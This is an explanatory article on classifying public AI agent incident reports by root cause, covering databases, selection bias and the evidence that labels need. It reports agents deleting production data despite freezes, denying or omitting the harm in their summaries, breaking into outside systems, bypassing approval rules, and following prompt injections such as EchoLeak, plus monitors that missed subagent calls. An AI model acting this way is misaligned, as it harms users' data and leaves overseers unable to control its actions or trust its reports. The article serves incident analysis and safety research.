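# How reliably can public reports of AI agent incidents be classified by root cause?

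## What is an agent incident report, and what counts as a root cause?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a command line, a web browser or a mailbox. Journalists, users and security researchers have published many accounts of agents that deleted data, went beyond their authority or followed instructions an attacker had planted. Researchers collect these accounts and sort them by cause, hoping to learn which safeguards would have prevented the harm. How reliably they can do this depends on how much detail the accounts contain and how the person sorting them defines "cause".

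In July 2025, Replit's coding agent, which builds software from plain-language descriptions, deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing, and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, later recovered the data by hand.

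The customer's own account, SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, supports at least three explanations. If the root cause is that the agent ignored its instructions, the remedy is a freeze enforced by software or a model that follows instructions more reliably. If it is that the agent could reach production, the live system that customers use, the remedy is to withhold that access until a person grants it for a limited time. If it is that development and production shared one database, the remedy is to split the database. Replit did split it, and its documentation page *Development and production* now describes a separate production database for published apps.

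These explanations are hard to separate. SaaStr discusses the shared database and the agent's access under a single heading, and with only one database the agent could hardly have built the app without touching live data. A coder can also add a detail without noticing, for example by paraphrasing SaaStr's "direct access" as "it had production credentials" when SaaStr does not mention credentials.

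### Reports, records and the collections that hold them

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an AI hazard. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies the idea to agents, defining an agent incident as an event that involves the use of an agent and directly or indirectly causes harm.

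A report is one published account of an event, such as a news story, a court filing or a social media post. A record is a database entry, which may combine several reports. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, treat the report as evidence and the record as an editor's short summary of that evidence. They add that the database documents allegations and does not determine whether every factual claim is true. Their guide asks for a description of about 500 characters, so a coder who reads only the record sees only what an editor chose to include in one paragraph.

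Five collections matter most here. The AI Incident Database (AIID) takes submissions from the public, and its editors build records from news stories, legal allegations and other public disclosures. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) counted more than 750 incidents in the database, based on over 3,000 reports. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in 2019 and, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, is independent of government and industry. It covers controversies as well as incidents. Anyone may propose a case through its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and its staff review the entries.

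The OECD's monitor runs largely without human editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day supplies clusters of stories, and language models filter these for incidents and hazards. A model then writes the summary and labels from three articles, and the OECD does not independently verify the contents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, published by the MIT AI Risk Repository, uses a language-model pipeline to label AIID's reports and gathers no cases itself.

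The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) is the only one of the five devoted to agents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source, from vulnerability advisories to court records, and merged 602 candidates into 487 records, each with a supporting quotation. They compared the five schemes and concluded that only AIR requires coders to record the mechanism by which an agent failed, though AIID partly covers this with optional labels. They disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which gives them an interest in the comparison, but the gap is real and matters to anyone trying to identify causes from a general collection.

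The collections also differ in what they include. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a user's data, but nobody documented harm to a customer. Under the OECD's definitions, this is a hazard. Kumar and colleagues include it and mark the harm as demonstrated, not realised. AIID's editors exclude such proofs of concept by default, but they accept near harm, such as a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. The collections therefore cover different sets of causes even before anyone classifies the incidents.

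A coder is the person or model that assigns the labels, and a codebook is the written rules that the coder follows. The AI Incident Database hosts labels made with a codebook from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. One question in the codebook is whether the event was a test that developers, producers or researchers ran in controlled conditions. Coders must answer "no" if a user ran the test or if it took place in uncontrolled conditions, and they may answer "maybe" only in cases that the other answers do not settle.

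### Harm, failure mode, contributing factor and root cause

Common labels often conflate four things that a causal analysis has to separate. The harm is the loss that somebody suffered, which at SaaStr was the missing records, until Lemkin recovered them. The failure mode is what the system did to cause the loss, which was to run destructive commands on live data during a freeze. Contributing factors are all the conditions that helped cause it, whether or not anyone singles them out, such as the shared database and the lack of any mechanism to enforce the freeze. The root cause is the contributing factor that a coder selects as the explanation under a stated rule.

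An OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, shows how easily a classification can mix levels. It groups press reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, which is a technology; child safety, which concerns the victims; cyberattacks, which are a means of causing harm; and privacy, whose breach is a harm. The themes suit the paper's purpose of following press attention, but counting reports by theme does not show how often each cause occurred.

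Lists made for agents have the same problem. Kumar and colleagues label their records with ten categories from OWASP, a software-security organisation. "Unexpected Code Execution" describes what happened, while "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities" describes where the fault entered, so a hostile plug-in that runs code on a user's machine fits both. Records within the list's scope have an average of 2.14 categories each.

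Even when the four levels are kept separate, the root cause depends on how far back the coder traces the causes. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the end of a chain. They place cognitive errors, which are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts, closest to the harm. Contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent meets) and system factors (training data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools) come earlier in the chain. The approach comes from accident investigation. In aviation, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act, its preconditions, supervision and the organisation.

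The Replit deletion can be traced back through a chain of causes. The records vanished because the agent ran destructive commands, which it did after its database queries came back empty, according to SaaStr. The commands reached live data because Replit's product was designed to use only one database. An investigator could go on to ask why the company chose that design. Depending on how far back a coder traces the chain, they could record the root cause as "bad reaction to an empty result" or "unsafe product design", and either would be factually correct.

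AIID's editors use a but-for test, which asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. This is a reasonable way to decide whether a case belongs in the database, but it cannot identify a root cause because every necessary link passes it. The records would have survived without the agent's commands, but also without the shared database. Paeth and colleagues add that such counterfactual questions sometimes cannot be answered, whatever access the investigator has.

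The codebook needs a rule for how far back coders should trace the causes of an incident. It might tell them to stop at the last event before the harm, or at the nearest condition that some named party could have changed. Under the second rule, the label depends on which party the coder considers. Replit could have split the database, and the model's developer could have trained the model to respect a freeze. When a factor could count as either system or context, Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to choose the category that best helps to identify a remedy. This is sound advice for an engineer repairing one failure, but it is a weakness when classifying hundreds of records, because two coders with different remedies in mind will label the same facts differently.

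### Missing, unenforced and undetected boundaries

One way to decide how far back to trace the cause is to stop at the boundary that should have kept the agent from causing the harm, and to classify that boundary as missing, unenforced or undetected. A boundary is missing if nobody set one, and unenforced if somebody set one but nothing made the agent keep to it. "Undetected" is shorthand for a boundary that the agent crossed without anyone noticing in time.

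These invented cases illustrate the labels. In a "missing" case, a company lets an agent book travel on a corporate card without setting a maximum price, and the agent reserves a suite at 4,000 euros a night. In an "unenforced" case, a sales agent's instructions forbid it to write to anyone outside the firm, but the mail tool accepts any address, and the agent sends a confidential price list to a competitor. In an "undetected" case, a bookkeeping agent may edit only the current month's entries, and the firm relies on a nightly report to catch any other edit. The report goes to the mailbox of an employee who has left, and the agent overwrites old entries for three weeks.

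The labels "undetected" and "unenforced" overlap, because an agent can cross a limit only if the limit is not enforced. The bookkeeping case counts as "undetected" only because the firm had chosen detection as its safeguard and an alarm on the first night would have kept the damage small. Coders will disagree on such cases unless the codebook states this reasoning. They can also misapply "missing", because a report that mentions no spending limit does not show that there was none. Under Kumar and colleagues' rule for source silence, the coder enters "unknown" when a source does not describe a guardrail.

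The scheme is also slanted toward the controls around the agent. It gives coders no way to record that the model misread its task, which Ezell and colleagues' category of cognitive errors does allow. This omission matters little to people who build permission systems, but it leaves people who train models without information about the part they could change.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently independent coders, or one coder at two different times, give the same label to the same material. Researchers often measure it with Cohen's kappa, which scores agreement between two coders after correcting for chance. Validity is whether the label correctly describes the event.

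Two coders can agree on a label and both be wrong if the report they read is wrong. After the deletion, Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. Suppose two coders read a news item that repeats this claim and contains nothing further about recovery, and their codebook asks whether any means of recovery existed. Both would answer no and enter "no backup" as a contributing factor. But Lemkin did recover the data, so engineers who acted on that label would build something Replit already had. The coders reasoned correctly from a false claim, and a third coder who read the same item would have made the same error.

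If the codebook allows only one right answer and two coders give different ones, at least one of them is wrong. Low reliability therefore limits how valid a set of labels can be, but high reliability does not establish that the labels are valid. Kumar and colleagues similarly caution that the quotations they use as evidence establish that a source made a claim, not that every detail of the claim is correct.

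### What depends on the labels

Engineers decide what to build based on their diagnosis of an incident. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced the separation of databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which users can discuss a project with the agent without risk to live code. SaaStr thought the separation would have prevented the deletion entirely, but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. A reader who considered the ignored freeze the root cause would therefore say the main problem was unsolved.

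Test writers also depend on root-cause labels. InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases, checks whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools, so every case involves an attacker. Kumar and colleagues found 92 records with no attacker, 87 of which involved real harm. Their catalogue is selective and doesn't give failure rates, but the counts show that a team that tests only against attacks will miss events like the Replit deletion.

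Public authorities will also count incidents by causes that others have assigned. The European Union's AI Act requires "serious" incidents to be reported to national authorities. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked for a root cause analysis, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the EU had not described how to conduct one or what information to use. Two companies could therefore stop at different points in the same chain of causes, both comply, and have their incidents recorded under different causes in the official statistics.

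## Which incidents become public, and how does that skew the causes on record?

A coder can classify an incident only if somebody noticed it, somebody was willing to tell outsiders, an outlet or researcher published an account, and a database editor found and accepted that account. Some kinds of event drop out at these steps much more often than others. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that raw incident counts mix how readily people report, how widely they use AI systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. Similarly, a cause may top a table because it is common, because it affects popular products, or because it produces the sort of event that people write about.

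### From the event to the record

Jason Lemkin noticed the Replit deletion because his records were gone. An agent that reads a folder outside its task leaves everything in place, so its user has nothing to notice. The agent's own summary may not reveal the problem either. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a project that collects reported incidents and rebuilds them offline to see whether current models repeat the harm. In the rebuilt incidents, the agent omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

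A boundary crossing that nobody ever detects cannot enter a database, so the label "undetected" covers only crossings that somebody detected late. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites one such late detection, in which an agent from the app-building company Lovable wrote a login check that admitted the people it should have blocked. The flaw went out in more than 170 apps before anyone noticed. The count of undetected crossings is therefore too low, however carefully coders label the cases. It also depends on logging, since a firm that keeps no logs will find fewer such cases than one that checks its logs every night.

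Developers can monitor their own agents more closely than most customers can, but they also miss some activity. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed calls to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts.

People who notice an incident may still not report it. McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, argues in the talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that accidents are politically difficult to share because safety data can also be evidence of product liability. Companies already collaborate on security problems, which he considers commercially simpler. If he is right, people's willingness to report an incident depends on its cause. A researcher who finds a vulnerability in someone else's product has an established way to publish it,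 while a company whose agent deleted a client's files has a reason to settle privately.

The law does little to make more incidents public. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported to authorities that have no mandate to publish the reports. The laws in California and New York apply to only a few developers, cover only the most serious events, and do not require public disclosure either.

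Individual users also leave some incidents unreported. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected incidents from posts on X, cautions that professional developers often cannot share transcripts because of confidentiality, and that less technical users may not realise odd behaviour is worth mentioning. The resulting posts over-represent dramatic events and people who like to post.

Journalists favour events that have a date, a victim and a loss. A deletion has all three, and if nobody can reverse it, it remains newsworthy until publication. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, observes that harms which build up slowly rarely produce a discrete event to report. For the same reason, journalists would be unlikely to report on an agent that misfiles a few invoices every week.

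Databases built on media coverage also over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' financial filings. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that public attention to AI inflates the number of reports while growing familiarity reduces it, and that under-reporting is probably by far the stronger effect.

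Public interest in AI stories can also lead to false entries in incident records. Wang, Alam and colleagues found a headline claiming that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, though the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

Editors make the final selection only from the accounts that reach them. Ezell and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot analyse the incident records that developers keep internally. Language also limits coverage, since Kumar and colleagues searched in English when they compiled AIR and relied on English summaries for some events elsewhere. MIT's tracker reuses reports from the AI Incident Database, and MIT warns users that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable.

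### Why selection changes the mix of causes

Suppose two causes each produce 100 incidents in a year. One leads agents to delete the wrong database, and the other leads them to read customer files unrelated to their task. If 20% of the deletions and 2% of the intrusions reach a public database, the record holds 20 deletions and 2 intrusions. A team relying on that record would expect to prevent 91% of these incidents by eliminating deletions, but would prevent only half.

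Reporting rates can differ tenfold between types of incident without an extreme bias at any single step, because the rates at each step multiply. Suppose victims notice every deletion and disclose half of them, outlets cover half of those disclosures, and editors admit 80% of what outlets cover. Then 20% of deletions end up on record (1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20). If victims notice a quarter of intrusions and disclose 40% of those, outlets cover a quarter of the disclosures, and editors again admit 80%, then 2% of intrusions end up on record (0.25 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.02).

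Collecting more data would not correct this skew. With ten times as many events, the record would hold 200 deletions and 20 intrusions, and deletions would still make up 91%. Researchers could estimate the true numbers by dividing each count by its reporting rate, but nobody knows the rates. Small counts would also make the estimates unreliable, because at a rate of 2% each additional record adds 50 events. If each of the 100 intrusions has an independent 2% chance of reaching the record, there is a 13% chance that none does and that the table omits intrusions entirely.

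### Comparing the record with ordinary use

Logs of everyday work can show what the public record leaves out. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between software developers and coding agents. A language model extracted every episode in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and 16,118 episodes remained after a second pass removed claims that the logs did not support.

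In 90.5% of these episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. The damage was easy to reverse in 8.44% and hard to reverse in 11 episodes, or 0.07%. By contrast, 32 (44%) of the 72 incidents in the ROGUE-AI catalogue that caused harm in the field involved data loss. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since ROGUE-AI covers more than coding agents and victims sometimes recover lost data, as Lemkin did. The severity labels are also rough: the model's labels matched the experts' on only 64% of a test sample. Even so, such labelling errors cannot easily explain a gap between 0.07% and 44%.

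The rare severe episodes also differed from the others. In most of the 11, the agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalising a release without confirmation or by rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. Five of the 11 damaged something outside the project, compared with about 3% of the easily reversed cases. The sample is small, but these differences suggest that a record of only severe events will give a different picture of the causes from a record of all events.

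These logs are also a selective sample, because they come from developers who chose to make their sessions public and show a failure only if the developer complained about it in the chat. Tang and colleagues expect broken rules and unrequested actions to draw complaints more reliably than small coding errors, which developers often fix without comment. Developers also stop many failures before they spread, and the same mistakes could become incidents if nobody were watching. Among the few episodes with a visible resolution, 91% needed the developer to push back.

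Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm by a user in the United States. They found two records for 2024 and twelve for 2025. From OpenAI's published figures and usage surveys, they estimated that there were actually 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. These estimates could be well off because they assume that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's, but the direction of the trend is still informative. The number of records grew sixfold, while the estimated share of at-risk conversations in which the chatbot responded this way fell from 60% to 33%.

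### What developers disclose about their own near misses

Companies that run agents at scale are the natural source for reports of small failures, and some have begun to publish. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's October 2026 account of unintended model actions in its evaluations and internal use, and an OpenAI report on an agent that reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the internet's address-lookup system.

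*Deviant Machines* (2026) tabulates many such disclosures, including an OpenAI training run in which an agent leaked an access key, another in which agents used a code repository as a message board, and an unmonitored agent at Anthropic that deleted jobs. Few of these would have made the news on their own. They add more to the range of recorded events than to knowledge of their causes. For nine of the smaller incidents, *Deviant Machines* rates confidence in the causal explanation as low in seven and medium in two, though it usually rates confidence that an autonomous agent performed the actions as high.

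Voluntary disclosure also skews the record. A company that invests more in detection finds more incidents and can look worse than a company that never checks, a bias that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* raises about disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that publishes some of its near misses also chooses which ones. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers report any concerning autonomous behaviour they observe internally, even if it did no serious harm. That would reduce the bias towards dramatic events, but the record would still omit behaviour that the developer's monitoring missed.

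### How the disclosure route shapes AIR

Kumar and colleagues recorded how each of the 487 events in AIR became public, so selection effects can be examined within a single catalogue. They distinguished attacks observed in the wild, safety failures (which involve no attacker), responsible disclosures of flaws in shipped products, and demonstrations by researchers. They also recorded whether a real party suffered a consequence, which they call realized harm.

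The route by which an incident became public closely predicts whether its record involves realized harm. Harm was realized in 92 of 110 in-the-wild records and 87 of 92 safety failures, but in only 2 of 199 responsible disclosures and 3 of 86 research demonstrations. The exceptions are unusual events, such as a demonstration in which the researcher's code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented. Across the whole catalogue, 184 records (38%) involve realized harm, a share that mostly reflects how many records came from each route.

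Kumar and colleagues' main analysis is limited to the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. Of these, 81 (24%) involve realized harm. A few publishers supply much of the material. One independent research site accounts for 75 of the records, none of which involves realized harm. The share with realized harm rises to 31% without that site and to 40% (67 of 166) without the ten largest source hosts.

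The share of records involving realized harm rises from 24% to 40% without the ten hosts because they supply 170 records, just over half of the total, including many demonstrations and only 14 records of realized harm. Neither figure is the correct one, since there is no correct set of websites to include. A standard confidence interval for the 24% runs from 20% to 29%, but it treats every record as independent. When Kumar and colleagues resampled whole hosts instead of single records, the interval widened to between 15% and 38%.

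The same problem weakens the catalogue's evidence that autonomy makes agents more dangerous. The share of records involving realized harm rises with the agent's autonomy, from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. The table regroups the counts that Kumar and colleagues published for the 336 records, and each cell gives the number involving realized harm first.

| Autonomy shown in the event | All records | In the wild and safety failures | Disclosures and demonstrations |
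|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval for key steps | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Most of the pattern disappears within each route. Assistants have a low overall share because researchers' findings make up 76 of their 83 records, while more than half of the records on fully autonomous systems come from the field. Kumar and colleagues also reweighted the full catalogue so that every autonomy level had the same mix of routes, and the shares were then 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. They do not treat these as corrected estimates, since some cells contain only one or two records. Autonomy may well affect risk, but measuring the effect would require data that AIR lacks on how many agents of each kind people use and for what work.

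### Prompt injection in demonstrations and in the field

The ROGUE-AI catalogue shows the same effect on causes directly. Wang, Alam and colleagues used language models to assign a root cause to each of 199 incidents. The most common cause across the catalogue is "untrusted instruction", with 82 incidents (41%). This is the cause behind prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the agent reads. A security team that saw only this total would reasonably make prompt injection its first priority.

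The 199 incidents combine groups with very different causes. Researchers demonstrated 89 of them as attacks on a shipped product, and 76 of those are prompt injection. Of the 72 that caused harm in the field, only 2 are prompt injection, and 62 had no attacker. The leading causes in the field were acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or recipient (23 incidents), and unchecked authority, meaning taking a high-impact step without the confirmation a human process would have required (21). Without the 89 demonstrations, the count for "untrusted instruction" would fall from 82 to about 6.

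"Goal overreach", in which an agent goes beyond the scope of its task to achieve its goal, accounts for 27 incidents, 21 of which took place in AI companies' evaluation environments. If the companies had kept their test results private, this cause would have ranked near the bottom of the list.

Everyday coding sessions produce another ranking. Tang and colleagues attributed 36% of their episodes to a failure to follow a clear instruction, whereas ROGUE-AI has 8 of 199 incidents (4%) under the comparable cause, disregard of an explicit rule. Some of the gap arises because the definitions differ and Tang and colleagues use their category partly for episodes that fit no other. But we would also expect a gap if most ignored instructions do little damage and never reach a journalist.

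Only 2 of the 72 field incidents are attributed to prompt injection, which could mean that attackers rarely use it or that their victims rarely find out. The catalogue doesn't contain enough information to tell which, so the low count doesn't show that prompt injection is harmless in practice. In 44 of the demonstrated attacks, the injected instructions led the agent to disclose data, which victims can easily miss. An attacker who copies a mailbox leaves the emails in place and has no reason to announce the theft. Data loss, which victims do notice, is the most common harm in the field group, at 32 of 72, against 10 for disclosure. Although demonstrations don't show how often anyone exploits the weakness, they do establish that it exists, which is useful to engineers.

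Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Eligible incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. More people were using agents, companies were publishing more about their own tests, and journalists had learned to look for such stories, any of which could have contributed to the rise. Wang, Alam and colleagues say that their catalogue probably over-represents incidents that people write about.

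### How much do the databases miss?

Comparing two databases that collect the same kind of event can help estimate how many incidents are missing. Wang, Zhu and colleagues took 20 incidents from AIAAIC and 16 from the AI Incident Database whose titles contained the word "agent". Only six appeared in both, so the two lists share 20% of their 30 distinct incidents.

Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate animal populations, a method called capture-recapture. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and count how many turn up in a second catch. Here, AIAAIC holds 6 of the AI Incident Database's 16 incidents, or 37.5%. If AIAAIC also holds 37.5% of all such incidents, of which it has 20, the total would be 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53. About 23 of those would be in neither database.

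The estimate is unstable because the overlap is so small. Four shared incidents would have given an estimate of 80, and eight would have given 40. More fundamentally, the method assumes that the two databases find incidents independently, which they do not. Both draw heavily on the press, so they will probably both include a widely reported incident and may both miss one that only a single trade publication mentions.

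Suppose, for example, that there are 100 incidents, 40 prominent and 60 obscure, and that each database catches half of the prominent ones and 5% of the obscure ones. Each then holds about 23 incidents, about 10 of which appear in both, and the formula gives a total of 52. The estimate misses nearly half of the incidents, almost all of them obscure.

Other kinds of dependence push the estimate upward. AIAAIC accepts controversies that the AI Incident Database may reject, which reduces the overlap and inflates the total. The overlap also shrinks if one editor writes "agent" in the title and another writes "bot" for the same event. Nobody knows how these errors balance, so 53 can't be treated as a minimum or a maximum. Even if the method worked perfectly, it could only count events that had some chance of entering both databases, which excludes intrusions that nobody noticed.

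Researchers lose further cases when they search the databases. Wang, Zhu and colleagues used product names, tags and title words to find agent incidents among 3,754 records, and kept 695 as their corpus. They then checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over, and found that 23 (8.2%) belonged in the corpus. This rate suggests that the search missed about 230 incidents (plausibly between roughly 150 and 330), so the corpus holds perhaps three-quarters of the agent incidents in the databases. All 23 fitted the existing categories of failure, which is good evidence that the list of categories is nearly complete. The proportions in each category could still be wrong, because incidents whose records never use the word "agent" may have different causes.

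### Delays of months

Some incidents are missing from the record only because they have not been disclosed yet. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) audited a set of incidents, mostly from tests and evaluations, and found that the events clustered between April and July 2026 and the disclosures between July and September.

The longest delay it describes involves an OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June. OpenAI detected the event 54 days later, on 11 August, and it was disclosed after another 44 days, on 24 September. For more than three months, no outside researcher could have included the case. AIR closed its collection on 5 September, eleven weeks after the event but before the disclosure, so the case could not appear in it.

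Incidents can become public much sooner when the victim discovers them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026, and Hugging Face published its own account that month. A catalogue compiled in early September would include the July break-in but omit the June one. For recent months, any catalogue will over-represent events that outsiders can see, compared with those that only a developer's logs reveal.

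Related incidents are also sometimes disclosed at different times. Anthropic reported three incidents from its cybersecurity evaluations on 30 July and a fourth on 9 September, and *Deviant Machines* marks its confidence in the causal explanation of these incidents as revised. A study that compares causes from one quarter to the next would need to wait several months after each quarter ends before collecting reports, and to record the collection date. Otherwise, late disclosures will look like a change in how agents fail.

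## What facts does a cause label need, and how often do reports supply them?

Even when an incident reaches a database, its sources may lack the facts needed to tell one cause from another. Ezell and colleagues propose a framework that traces an incident back through cognitive errors to contextual and system factors, and they list the evidence an investigator would need to confirm each kind of factor. Public reports contain little of that evidence.

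### The evidence for each kind of factor

System factors, such as training data and scaffolding, stay the same from one use of an agent to the next, so a single fault in them can produce a whole class of incidents. Even developers may struggle to identify such a fault. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could say only that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

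Contextual factors vary with the deployment. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-support agent that sometimes gives generic advice because the order system limits how many requests it accepts. Someone who read only the chat might blame the model, but the tool's error log would show the rejected requests.

The term "cognitive error" refers to a visible flaw in an agent's behaviour and does not imply that the agent has a mind. A coding agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code (observation), fail to understand that a subscription needs repeated billing (understanding), build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action execution).

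To tell these factors apart, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. Ezell and colleagues divide these into 18 kinds of information and mark which factors each can help identify. Fourteen can help identify contextual factors, but only five can help identify cognitive errors: the model's reasoning traces (the text in which it works through a task), its responses and actions, log metadata such as timestamps, the system's exact settings, and access to the model itself. The last two are mainly useful for reconstructing the incident.

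Users sometimes post screenshots of an agent's responses, but developers and deployers usually hold the rest of the evidence. The public has the least evidence about causes that involve the agent's judgement, although journalists can easily blame that judgement in a headline.

Limited evidence also leads to vague labels. The AI Incident Database attributes a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias". Ezell and colleagues argue that with more information, a coder could establish, for instance, whether poor instructions to human raters had biased the model's training.

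Logs also expire. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. It had agreed with some customers to store nothing. OpenAI took 54 days to notice that its agent had entered the Australian Medicare portal. Under a 30-day limit, the logs of such an event would be deleted before anyone looked for them.

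### What the public knows about EchoLeak

EchoLeak is a Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability that researchers demonstrated in June 2025. Ezell and colleagues use it to show how much of a causal analysis public information can support. The advisories establish that an attacker could hide instructions in an email, that Copilot followed them and revealed confidential data, and that Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. The user did not have to click anything in the email, although Kumar and colleagues note that Copilot retrieved it while handling a request from the user. These facts are enough to label the case "prompt injection", but several explanations for why the injection worked remain possible.

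Copilot's scaffolding neither filtered out the email nor stopped the reply, but its design and limits are not public, so the reason is unclear. A filter may have examined the email and passed it, or the email may have reached the model by a route that had no filter. Logs from the scaffolding's components would show which happened, and the system documentation would show what the filter was meant to catch.

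The public also doesn't know which wordings would have worked. A narrow filter might be an adequate fix if only one elaborate phrasing succeeds, but the weakness is more basic if almost any hidden request does. Investigators could find one successful wording in a log of the email and the prompts that Copilot built from it, but they would need access to the same version of the system to test others.

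Finally, Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own request, an error of understanding that clearer marking of outside text might prevent. Or it may have recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway, an error of decision-making that calls for different training or a block outside the model. The reasoning trace is the document most likely to show which error occurred, though Ezell and colleagues caution that a trace does not always reflect the reasoning behind an action.

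Microsoft's change log for the patch would help answer all of these questions. Readers would still have to interpret it carefully, because a company may fix a vulnerability by adding whichever barrier is quickest to build and leave the original fault in place.

These gaps also prevent a coder from applying the three-way boundary scheme. The label is "unenforced" if Copilot had a rule against sending data to outsiders and the check failed, or "missing" if nobody had set a limit on that route. The summary by Ezell and colleagues fits either label.

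### A checklist for boundary labels

A coder needs answers to five questions to choose between "missing", "unenforced" and "undetected". Nobody has measured how often each kind of source answers them, so the last column of the table is a judgement about who is likely to know the answers and publish them. A postmortem is a company's own published analysis of a failure.

| Question | What the answer settles | Most likely source |
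|---|---|---|
| Did anyone set a limit? | Whether the boundary was missing | Victim's post, which news stories often repeat |
| Where was the limit: in the chat, the product's settings, a written policy or access rules? | Whether the agent or any software could apply it | Victim's post for the chat; company postmortem for the rest |
| Could anything technically block the action? | Whether the limit was unenforced | Company postmortem or security advisory |
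| What permissions did the agent hold, and who granted them? | Whether the action exceeded its authority, and who could have prevented it | Company postmortem; court or regulatory file |
| Who received an alert, and when? | Whether the crossing went undetected | Company postmortem with a timeline; court or regulatory file |

Victims can usually quote the limits they set themselves. Jason Lemkin, for example, could publish his code freeze because he had typed it into the chat. But as Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out, an agent treats a ban in a prompt as one request to weigh against others, so quoting the ban does not show that anything would have blocked the action. Victims also rarely see the vendor's standing instructions, so they cannot say whether those set a limit too.

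A limit can also disappear during a task. In a case that Wang, Alam and colleagues describe, a user told an OpenClaw personal assistant only to suggest which emails to delete. The assistant lost this instruction when it condensed its conversation history, and then deleted more than 200 emails. A coder who knew only about the instruction would think the agent had disregarded it.

Permissions are harder to establish because the owner may be mistaken about them. At PocketOS, a coding agent from Cursor deleted the production database and its backups using an access token for the hosting service Railway. The token's stated purpose was to manage web domains, but according to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, it could also delete production data. The owner could have honestly told a journalist that the agent only had access to domains.

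An agent's permissions can also let it bypass a required control. Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite a report that Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve production changes, and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Wang, Alam and colleagues cite a news report that quotes Amazon blaming "misconfigured access controls". Anyone classifying the incident would need to see the access settings to decide between the two accounts.

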